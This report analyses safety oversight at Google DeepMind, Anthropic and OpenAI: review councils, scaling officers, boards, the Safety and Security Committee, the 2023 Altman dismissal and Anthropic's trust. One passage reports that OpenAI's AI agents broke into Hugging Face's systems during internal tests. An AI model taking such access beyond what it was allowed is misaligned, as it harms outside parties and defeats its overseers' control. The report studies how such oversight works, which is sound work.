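Google DeepMind divides safety review among several councils. Shane Legg, a co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from very capable systems. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and products more broadly. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who leads the company's responsibility work, have co-chaired it. Google also has a company-wide Trust and Compliance Council.

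The councils' formal role comes from Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Under the February 2025 version, evaluators set an alert threshold for each serious danger, low enough that a model triggers it before reaching the dangerous level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff write a response plan, which the "appropriate" governance bodies must review and approve. The framework names the three councils as examples of such bodies. If a model has reached the dangerous level, Google may not make it generally available until a governance body has accepted the argument that it is safe enough.

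Google's councils have the right to approve, which is stronger than the SAG's right to advise. It is hard to say how much stronger, because Google has not specified which council decides in a given case, how it reaches a decision, or whether Google's chief executive can reverse it. The councils also include or answer to senior executives, so their approval may be an independent check or may come from the same people who would have made the decision anyway.

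Google has used this process. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, and that the company was responding by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. This suggests that the threshold led to some action, but it does not show whether a council asked for anything the staff had not already proposed.

Meta and xAI rely more on ordinary management. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a leadership team reads the risk assessment and then approves the release, asks for more information or requires stronger safeguards. Reviewers from several disciplines may advise that team, much as the SAG advises OpenAI's leadership, but they do not form a standing group with its own chair and terms. xAI's 2025 framework provided for "risk owners", each responsible for a danger such as cyberattacks. Naming an owner makes it clear who should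 deal with a problem, but does not in itself give that person the right to stop a release.

### The roles compared

The table covers the three companies with a named officer or group.

| | Anthropic's responsible scaling officer | OpenAI's SAG | Google DeepMind's councils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | RSP 3.4 (July 2026) | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) |
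| Who appoints the holder? | The policy doesn't specify | OpenAI's leadership; members serve one-year terms | The framework doesn't specify |
| What triggers review? | A Risk Report every three to six months, and relevant development or release decisions | A new or updated model that might reach a threshold and that no earlier Safeguards Report covers | A model reaching an alert threshold |
| Who makes the final decision? | The chief executive and the officer together | The chief executive or a designated person | An "appropriate" governance body |
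| Who can overrule it? | The policy gives nobody a routine right to do so; the board and the LTBT must approve reports that rely heavily on rivals' risks | The board | The framework doesn't specify |
| What must the company publish? | A Risk Report that discloses each redaction, and a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in between | For major releases, the tests, their results and the reasons for release, plus the safeguards if the model is above High; OpenAI may redact or summarise | No regular public report; Google aims to inform governments of serious risks that it has not dealt with |

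OpenAI's board has the clearest written right to reverse an executive's decision.

### The ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4

The best-documented use of the officer's joint authority came on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never used before. Unlike with every earlier model, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 could give serious help to a person with basic technical training who wanted to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Version 2 of the RSP therefore required Anthropic to treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold, even though Anthropic had not established that it had.

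The rule appears to have made a difference. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released on the same day, kept the ASL-2 safeguards, so the company did not simply move everything it sold to ASL-3. The new safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers for help with such weapons. Classifiers use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. Anthropic's researchers had reported earlier that year that a research version increased the computing power needed to run a model by about 24%.

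The policy had affected the company's work well before the launch. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of RSP updates, Anthropic (2026) described its plans for ASL-3, including classifiers, already being built, that would check requests and answers in real time. The safeguards were ready by the time the chief executive and the officer had to decide about Opus 4, so approving them did not delay a finished product by months. Anthropic later called this effect a "forcing function" and counted it as one of the policy's successes. The policy gave safety staff a deadline they could cite when asking for engineers and money.

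The standard changed on 14 May, eight days before the release. Under version 2.2, ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights, or insiders working for a foreign state. Of these, the previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen because users got around the safeguards than because an employee stole the model.

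That argument is reasonable for the risk of weapons misuse. The timing still makes it hard to know whether Anthropic would have met the earlier standard. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the RSP, which the board approves after consulting the trust. The two people who had to certify the safeguards therefore also helped decide what the safeguards should be.

The Opus 4 case is good evidence that a written rule changed a release, but weaker evidence about the officer's influence. No public record shows that the officer and the chief executive disagreed about the release, or that the officer has ever refused to approve one. The outcome would have looked the same if the chief executive had decided alone under the same rule.

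OpenAI has taken a similar approach. It says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In July 2025, for example, it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, with the safeguards it requires for High biological and chemical capability. This rule helps safety staff because they only have to show that a model might have crossed the threshold.

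### Anthropic's lapses in the first year

Rules can constrain a company only if someone checks whether it follows them. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP, in October 2024, it found four cases in which it had not met the full letter of the policy:

- It finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of how well a model works on its own, although the policy could be read as requiring an update to the text first.
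- Some evaluations lacked basic methods for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts.
- In one area, staff had not designed the tests to show that a model was at least a factor of six in effective compute away from danger, as the policy required.

Anthropic concluded that all four posed minimal risk. The late evaluations are probably the least important, because three days are unlikely to change what a test finds, and Anthropic said the extra time had improved the results. Leaving out step-by-step reasoning is more serious, because it can make a model look less capable than it is. The chief executive and the officer would then be relying on evidence that understated the risk. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have made much difference, and it had disclosed the weakness in its internal Capability Report.

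In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded partly by changing the rule. It extended the deadline from three months to six because staff had found that the shorter deadline made them repeat tests when they could have been improving them. It dropped the requirement for a sixfold margin because nobody knew how to measure one with confidence. It also clarified the wording about the autonomy tests. In the fourth case, which involved weak test methods, it started tracking such gaps.

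The episode still shows a weakness in the officer's position. The officer oversees compliance and also helps propose changes to the policy, so a company that misses a requirement can ask the same person to help relax it. In later versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

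The review does count in Anthropic's favour in one respect. The company published lapses that outsiders would have had little chance of discovering, and it had no legal duty to do so. This was possible because the policy set exact deadlines and margins, and it is much harder to catch a company breaking a promise to use good judgement.

### Has OpenAI's leadership rejected the SAG's advice?

No public record shows OpenAI's leadership rejecting a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), but it could have happened. For major releases, OpenAI has to publish the test results and its reasons for going ahead, but not what the SAG recommended, so a chief executive could overrule the group without disclosing the disagreement.

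OpenAI sometimes publishes the findings of its Safety Advisory Group. In its April 2025 safety report for the o3 and o4-mini models, the company said the group had reviewed the results and placed both models below High in every category. That finding allowed OpenAI to release them without new safeguards, so this case doesn't show how the company responds when the group's advice is unwelcome.

Employees can more easily notice than the public when leadership rejects the SAG's recommendation. They can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. An employee who saw that OpenAI had released a model against the group's advice could object internally. But because the framework allows leadership to overrule the group, the employee would have to argue that the decision itself was wrong, not that it broke the rules.

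If leadership has accepted every recommendation, the SAG may have a great deal of authority, or it may have learned which recommendations leadership will accept and stopped making the others. The second explanation is a serious possibility because leadership appoints the group's members. OpenAI's internal record of the group's reasoning could help to show which explanation is right, especially if it includes early drafts in which the SAG asked for more than it finally recommended.

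## What have OpenAI's board and its safety committee done with their powers?

OpenAI's board used its greatest power in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but it backed down within five days. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has since used its narrower power to delay releases at least twice, apparently without resistance.

### Five days in November 2023

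OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Its directors were responsible for its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and had no duty to make money for investors. A majority of them could dismiss the chief executive without asking anyone else, including Microsoft, the largest investor.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Natasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. In a public statement they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair of the board, and he resigned from the company the same day.

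Talks over the weekend failed to bring Altman back, and the board named an outsider as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team, and assured OpenAI's staff of jobs there too. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted days earlier to dismiss Altman, also signed it. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

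Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, three of the four directors who had used the board's strongest power by firing Altman, lost their seats as a result. The fourth, D'Angelo, stayed. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined as new directors, and Altman regained his seat in March 2024. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, later testified that the new directors had worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site.

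### What the directors said under oath

The directors' reasons came out more fully in the spring of 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission. In a video deposition played to the jury, McCauley described "buckets of concerns" about Altman: resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders. She said that his behaviour had caused "repeated crisis events" and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She said there were also growing doubts about whether the board was really overseeing the for-profit side, at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

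Toner testified that a "pattern of behavior" involving "honesty and candor", rather than any single action, led to Altman's dismissal, according to The Verge's live coverage (Lopatto, 2026). She had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. This did not surprise her, because she was used to the board knowing little, but she concluded that Altman did not want to help the directors oversee the company.

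On this account, the directors had the formal authority to dismiss Altman but often knew too little to judge what he was doing. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal can find things out if she makes the effort. But a part-time director depends largely on management for information, so a chief executive can keep real authority by telling the board less.

Altman disputed this account. He criticised how the board had handled his removal, spoke of "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). DW, the German broadcaster, reported that Musk's lawyer confronted him with a former director's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying" and with seven former OpenAI officials who had called him untrustworthy. Altman replied that he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. His critics included former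 colleagues as well as directors, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* names Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, among those whose testimony the lawyers used.

KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict did not settle who was right about Altman's dismissal. Both accounts of the dismissal come from people with something at stake. The former directors had lost a public fight with Altman, and Altman was defending his job, since Musk wanted the court to remove him.

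### Why the board gave way

The board explained Altman's dismissal badly. It offered little beyond its statement, while McCauley and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". In March 2024, WilmerHale, a law firm the new board hired to review the episode, found that the old board had rushed the decision without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond.

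Even if the board had explained its decision better, employees would have had a financial reason to oppose it. They were expecting to sell some of their shares to outside investors through a tender offer, whose value depended on the company surviving. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* attributes the board's reversal to staff siding with Altman while Microsoft worked to restore the status quo. Microsoft's job offer made the staff's threat to resign believable, because they could have kept working together at a company that already supplied OpenAI's computing power. The directors could have stood by their decision, but they risked losing nearly all of OpenAI's staff.

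The case against Altman may also have been too weak. WilmerHale concluded that the board acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. A pattern of small deceptions is harder to explain to 770 employees than a single serious act.

The testimony suggests that the directors had a stronger case than they made in public. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, and that it should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. Musk's side paid Schizer as an expert witness, and he based his opinions on facts that Musk's lawyers had asked him to assume.

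The board probably reversed Altman's dismissal mostly because it depended on staff and Microsoft. The board's vague statement made it easier for staff to assume that the directors had no good reason. If the directors had published examples, they might have split the staff, but the share sale and the jobs at Microsoft would still have given employees strong reasons to side with Altman. Without other jobs to go to, employees might have accepted even a poorly explained dismissal for longer.

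OpenAI's board may still have power in smaller disputes, even though its dismissal of Altman failed. The dismissal threatened the jobs and savings of almost everyone at the company. Delaying one model by a few weeks threatens neither, so employees would have much less reason to revolt.

### A safety committee with Altman on it

The SSC had little power or independence when the board created it on 28 May 2024. Its role was to make recommendations to the full board on important safety and security decisions. Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were D'Angelo, Altman and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Five of OpenAI's technical and policy leaders also sat on the committee, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and alignment science (OpenAI, 2024).

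Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, had left earlier that month, and Leike had criticised the company when he left. Fortune (2024) described Altman as leading a new safety team weeks after he had dismantled the old one. Outsiders had good reason to doubt that the committee could check Altman, the chief executive, because he helped to write its recommendations, the staff members on it worked for him, and he sat on the board that would receive its advice.

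Senior safety staff served with directors on the committee, which gave most of them more access to directors than they would normally have. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, joined during the review.

As a result of the review, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on 16 September, that the SSC would become an independent board committee under Kolter, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as its other members. Altman, Taylor and the staff members were no longer on it. The committee gained the power, shared with the full board, to delay a release. It would also approve a new safety framework with defined criteria for launching a model.

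The change gave the committee more formal authority and independence but removed the members who knew most about OpenAI's models. Of the four who remained, only Kolter was an AI safety researcher. The committee had to rely on briefings from company leaders and on what OpenAI called "regular engagement" with its safety and security teams.

OpenAI gave one example of the committee's early work, a review of the launch criteria and safety test results for o1, a new reasoning model. OpenAI did not report that the review had changed anything.

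### The agreements with California and Delaware

The committee could easily have lost its authority over the business. OpenAI originally planned to leave the nonprofit as a separate charity while a new for-profit company made the AI. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring, interpreted the plan as leaving the charity with "no explicit connection to AI safety or security". Former employees were among those who objected to the plan.

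Two state officials had the legal standing to block OpenAI's restructuring. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. After pressure from both attorneys general, OpenAI announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. That October, the attorneys general agreed not to object to the revised plan in return for commitments from OpenAI.

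The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains most of the detail, and Delaware's terms are similar. The commitments that matter most for safety oversight are these:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit. Its chair must stay off the company's board but receives the information that the company's directors regularly get.
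- The SSC can require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
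- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs to support its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.
- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model that stays below every threshold can normally launch, but the SSC can still halt its release, for instance because of a danger that the thresholds don't cover. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that the committee's job covers the effects of chatbots on people's mental health as well as catastrophic risks.

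The approval right could be even more important than the right to halt releases. With only the right to halt, the committee has to notice a problem and act in time to stop a launch, whereas a release that needs approval cannot launch until the members are satisfied. The contract that defines the approval right is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which actions require approval or whether silence counts as consent.

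Directors of a public benefit corporation can normally cite revenue as one reason for a risky launch. OpenAI's directors cannot, because they must consider only the mission on safety matters. They could still argue that a launch serves the mission, because the revenue pays for safety research or because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. A director who mainly wanted the revenue could make the same argument, and an outsider would struggle to prove the real motive.

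Much also depends on what counts as a "safety and security" issue, a term OpenAI has not publicly defined. For example, ordering more computing power looks like a commercial decision, but it could speed up the development of a dangerous model.

Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers his committee already had. They mainly made those powers harder to remove. OpenAI can rewrite the Preparedness Framework when it chooses, but it must notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the SSC's authority. California and OpenAI can end their agreement only if both consent in writing, and a court in San Francisco would hear disputes about it. Safety staff and the public are not parties to the agreement, so they depend on the attorney general to notice and act on a breach.

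The nonprofit also has a financial interest in the company's success. It received a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion at the time, according to LAist. It controls the board through a special class of shares and would keep that control even if the stake lost value. But a long halt to an important model could cost the nonprofit billions of dollars it had planned to give away, and a director could sincerely regard that as harm to the mission.

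### Two formal delays

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Days later, Kolter told O'Brien that the safety committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, saying its proceedings were confidential.

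He gave a fuller answer six months later in court, where he disclosed the two formal requests for a delay. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the trial transcript, in which he added that "many other times" the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also ended up delaying the model. He said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

The data requests, unlike the formal requests, suggest that OpenAI treats the committee's final review as a step that a release has to pass. A launch slips because of an unanswered question only if the company is waiting for the answer. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group can also ask for more evidence, but leadership may go ahead without it. Sizov (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, described the SSC as having the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models.

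Kolter's evidence also partly answers Weissman's complaint. When Weissman said there was no evidence of the nonprofit using its control, he correctly described what the public could see. But the committee may already have delayed models by then, and confidentiality would have kept him from knowing.

Kolter's testimony gives too little detail to judge how much the committee achieved. He did not name the two models or say how long the delays lasted, what worried the committee, or whether OpenAI changed the models before releasing them. His account would fit, for example, OpenAI postponing a launch by three days so that staff could finish a test they had already begun, or the committee making the company spend two months rebuilding its safeguards. Only the second would be strong evidence that the committee can force decisions that seriously hurt the business.

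The dates of the requests are also missing. Kolter became chair in September 2024 and testified in May 2026, so the requests may have come before or after the agreements with the attorneys general. If they came before, OpenAI was complying with a rule it had set for itself. The requests cannot include the delays to OpenAI's Astra models, which came after he testified.

The lack of pushback is hard to interpret. Managers may have given way because they knew the committee could stop a release if they refused, in which case the formal power worked without anyone invoking it. The committee may also have asked only for delays that managers could easily accept. Kolter would have seen open resistance, but he might not have known if a team had quietly narrowed a launch to avoid a difficult review. He also had a reason to present his committee as effective, although he was under oath.

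Even so, this is better evidence than exists for most safety bodies in AI companies. Knowing how many releases the committee reviewed would help in interpreting the two requests, because two delays in ten reviews would suggest a much more demanding committee than two in a hundred.

### Part-time directors and overlapping boards

In early September 2026, two nonprofits, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, assessed OpenAI's compliance in a report for Not For Private Gain. They called the restructuring a major loss for the public, but because of Kolter's testimony they rated OpenAI compliant on the SSC's power to halt releases. Their main concern was whether the committee had the time, staff and independence to use its powers well.

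All the committee's members are part-time. The report found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. The hires it announced were mostly for grantmaking and general operations, and it had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

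When the agreements came out, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel and one of the report's authors, had told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if Kolter's committee could hire staff. He also thought that the commitments could prove to be "just the words on paper".

The committee may have help despite the lack of public evidence. It meets with OpenAI's safety teams, and under the agreements the nonprofit can draw on the company's employees. But these employees ultimately work for the chief executive, whose launches the committee reviews. A small staff answering only to Kolter could read the test results in full and notice what a briefing had left out.

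The nonprofit is in a strong position to get such a staff, because its board has the final word on what resources it reasonably needs. If the SSC is short of help, the directors have either not asked for it or not insisted. Their overlapping roles may be part of the reason. When the report came out, all ten of the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. A director who demanded expensive resources for the nonprofit would be demanding them from a company they helped run.

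The report also found that six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and two directors appointed in July 2026 run banks that are OpenAI customers. The SSC looks more independent than the full board, since only one of the six, D'Angelo, was among its four members when OpenAI made it independent. His company, Quora, runs Poe, a major OpenAI customer.

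The directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each. The training may remind them to ignore profits in safety decisions, but it can't remove their outside interests. These directors also decide whether the nonprofit keeps the special shares that give it control. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public, and the report asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's control and the committee's contractual rights would survive the sale. The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a serious reduction in its rights.

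In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee the investigation. The most troubling gap is that Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about warning signs in the preceding months. A power to halt releases would have been of limited use anyway, because the agents were running in internal tests of an unreleased system.

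The first annual report on OpenAI's mission could fill some of these gaps. OpenAI had not published it by early September, still almost two months before the first anniversary of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include the wording of the safety committee's approval right, the occasions when the committee had delayed a model, and the staff and money available to it. It also asked for the board resolution of 15 September 2024 that defines the committee's authority. The agreement requires only that the report demonstrate progress toward the mission, so OpenAI could publish one that barely mentions the committee.

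OpenAI has said little in public about the committee's independence. LAist reported in 2025 that the company did not respond when the news organisation CalMatters asked about safeguards for the nonprofit's independence. By September 2026, according to Sizov, Kolter had not commented publicly on the company's recent security incidents. OpenAI did not answer when TechCrunch asked what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety.

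### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, addressed one of the criticisms by announcing that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the SSC. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The foundation said that, as an adviser there, he would recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

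Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment, about six weeks before the deadline, gave the nonprofit the second independent director that the agreements required. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critique published a year after the agreements, judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent, because nine of the eleven directors still sat on both boards. If the SSC's other members have not changed since 2025, three of its five members also sit on the company's board and could outvote Kolter and Christiano.

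The appointment does more for the committee's expertise, since two members can now question a technical claim in detail, which makes it harder for managers to win an argument by knowing more. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He did not think that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and warned that these numbers were subjective. He also said that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Because the committee's proceedings are confidential, it is hard to apply that standard to the committee's own work.

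Two months later he was more worried. He said of AI companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

The SSC might have the authority to act on that view at OpenAI. Its explicit power to halt applies to releases, but its oversight and approval right extend to the safety of model development. An order to stop research would test the committee's authority far more than the two delays Kolter described. It would threaten OpenAI's position against its rivals and therefore the value of its employees' shares, a factor that helped to defeat the board in 2023. Neither OpenAI nor the committee has announced such an order.

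## Has Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust changed any decisions?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has changed who sits on Anthropic's board by electing four directors. According to press reports in 2026, its trustees also encouraged a cautious release of an AI model called Mythos. No public evidence shows that the trust has stopped or delayed a release, and it doesn't seem to have a general right to do so.

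### How the trust works

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, and can remove or sue them. Many companies also pay directors partly in shares. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it argued that these arrangements push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first, even when the company's products could harm people who have no dealings with it. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic is allowed to consider those people's interests, but they cannot hold its directors to account. Anthropic created the trust to hold directors to account on their behalf.

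The trust's power comes from its Class T stock, which no one else holds and which carries no right to profits. This stock lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. The trust has no vote on most other shareholder matters.

The trust gained its right to elect directors in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the original plan, which the three helped to draft as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised it a majority within four years regardless of fundraising. The company wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested structure, and thought that a young company works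 better with fewer people to consult. The board now has seven seats, and the trust elects four of them.

Anthropic must also notify the trust before it takes certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples from the company's charter, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of most of the company's shares. The notice gives the trustees time to object but no power to block the action.

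Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They serve one-year terms, after which their fellow trustees decide whether they should stay. Trustees cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic, because a trustee with shares could lose money by electing directors who delay a profitable model.

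The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to their purpose, but the company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or if the effort would clearly outweigh the benefit. OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 but, by their own account, struggled to find out what he was doing. Anthropic's trustees have a stronger formal right to information than a body that relies on briefings, but they still need to know what to ask for.

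### Could the trust stop a release?

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the securities filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees objected to a launch, they would first have to persuade the directors. If that failed, they could replace the directors they had elected, and the new directors could order the chief executive to wait. This might take weeks, and customers could be using the model by then. The new directors would also have their own legal duties and would not have to follow the trustees' wishes.

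A Wall Street Journal article, which appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described a stronger trust that can block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. This may refer to the trust's influence through the board, or to its few narrow rights of refusal. For example, nobody can convert the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares without its consent, according to loops.

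The trust must also approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on the risks from rivals' models, so the trustees could refuse to let Anthropic use its competitors' behaviour as an excuse. No public record shows that Anthropic has asked them to approve such a report, or that they have refused one.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release directly, so it is better placed than Anthropic's trust to intervene in a single launch. The trust is better suited to slow decisions, such as whether to sell the company or replace a chief executive who repeatedly ignores warnings.

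### Four seats but three directors

Reports are correct that the trust controls four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. It has elected Jay Kreps, a software executive; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. But Kreps resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, when loops described the board.

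The vacancy left the trust's directors without a majority on the board. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Daniela Amodei, its president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. If the board split evenly between the trust's directors and the others, the chief executive had the deciding vote. The trustees had waited years for the right to elect a majority, then did not fully use it for at least four months.

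The trust had been slow to appoint directors before. In 2024 it left a board seat empty after a director departed. That year AI Lab Watch, a website that monitored AI companies' safety practices, complained that Anthropic had not disclosed whether the trust had elected the director it was due to choose in autumn 2023.

Finding directors who understand AI and have no conflict of interest may take a long time. The trustees may also have felt little urgency if they trusted Anthropic's management. Whatever the reason, the delay could matter in a crisis, when an extra director could decide the vote.

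The trust has had trouble keeping its own seats filled too:

- In 2023 Anthropic's board appointed Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson.
- Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024.
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined in 2025.
- In January 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, joined, and Bahl and Robinson left, as Anthropic (2026) announced.
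- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined that summer.
- Cuéllar left in August 2026 and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

The reported figure of three trustees out of five was therefore accurate from August until Stubbs joined, bringing the number to four. Public announcements don't show all five seats filled at any time since Matheny left.

Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee, and in January he was planning to move to Stanford University. Still, the ban on holding equity is less effective if a trustee can go straight to a paid job at the company, because a trustee who hopes for such a job has a financial reason to stay on good terms with its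 leaders.

The current trustees also don't include a specialist in AI safety. Shah, who chairs the trust, runs a global health organisation. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trust's choice of directors supports this view. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell in October 2026. Both have run or helped to run large organisations, but neither is an AI researcher, so they would probably find it hard to challenge a technical claim from Anthropic's staff. OpenAI's equivalent committee has two members who could do so, including Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee.

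### The trustees and Mythos

Anthropic at first gave access to Mythos only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws before attackers could exploit them. Trustees reportedly encouraged this limited rollout.

If they did, their request would pass the test of whether a change delayed the company's work or cost it money. Anthropic could probably have earned more, at least in the short term, by selling Mythos to everyone, and a limited release also gives competitors time to catch up.

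It is much less clear that the trustees changed Anthropic's plans. Executives who had already seen how well the model could find security flaws had their own reasons to restrict it, including the damage to the company if criminals used it. A shortage of computing power could have been another reason. "Encouraged" could mean that the trustees talked reluctant executives out of a general release, or that they praised a plan the executives had brought to them. To tell which happened, an outsider would need evidence such as a dated launch plan that Anthropic abandoned after the trustees objected.

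No sworn testimony or published document links the decision to the trust. The press reports are some evidence, but both sides benefit from this story because it makes the trustees look active and Anthropic look responsive to them.

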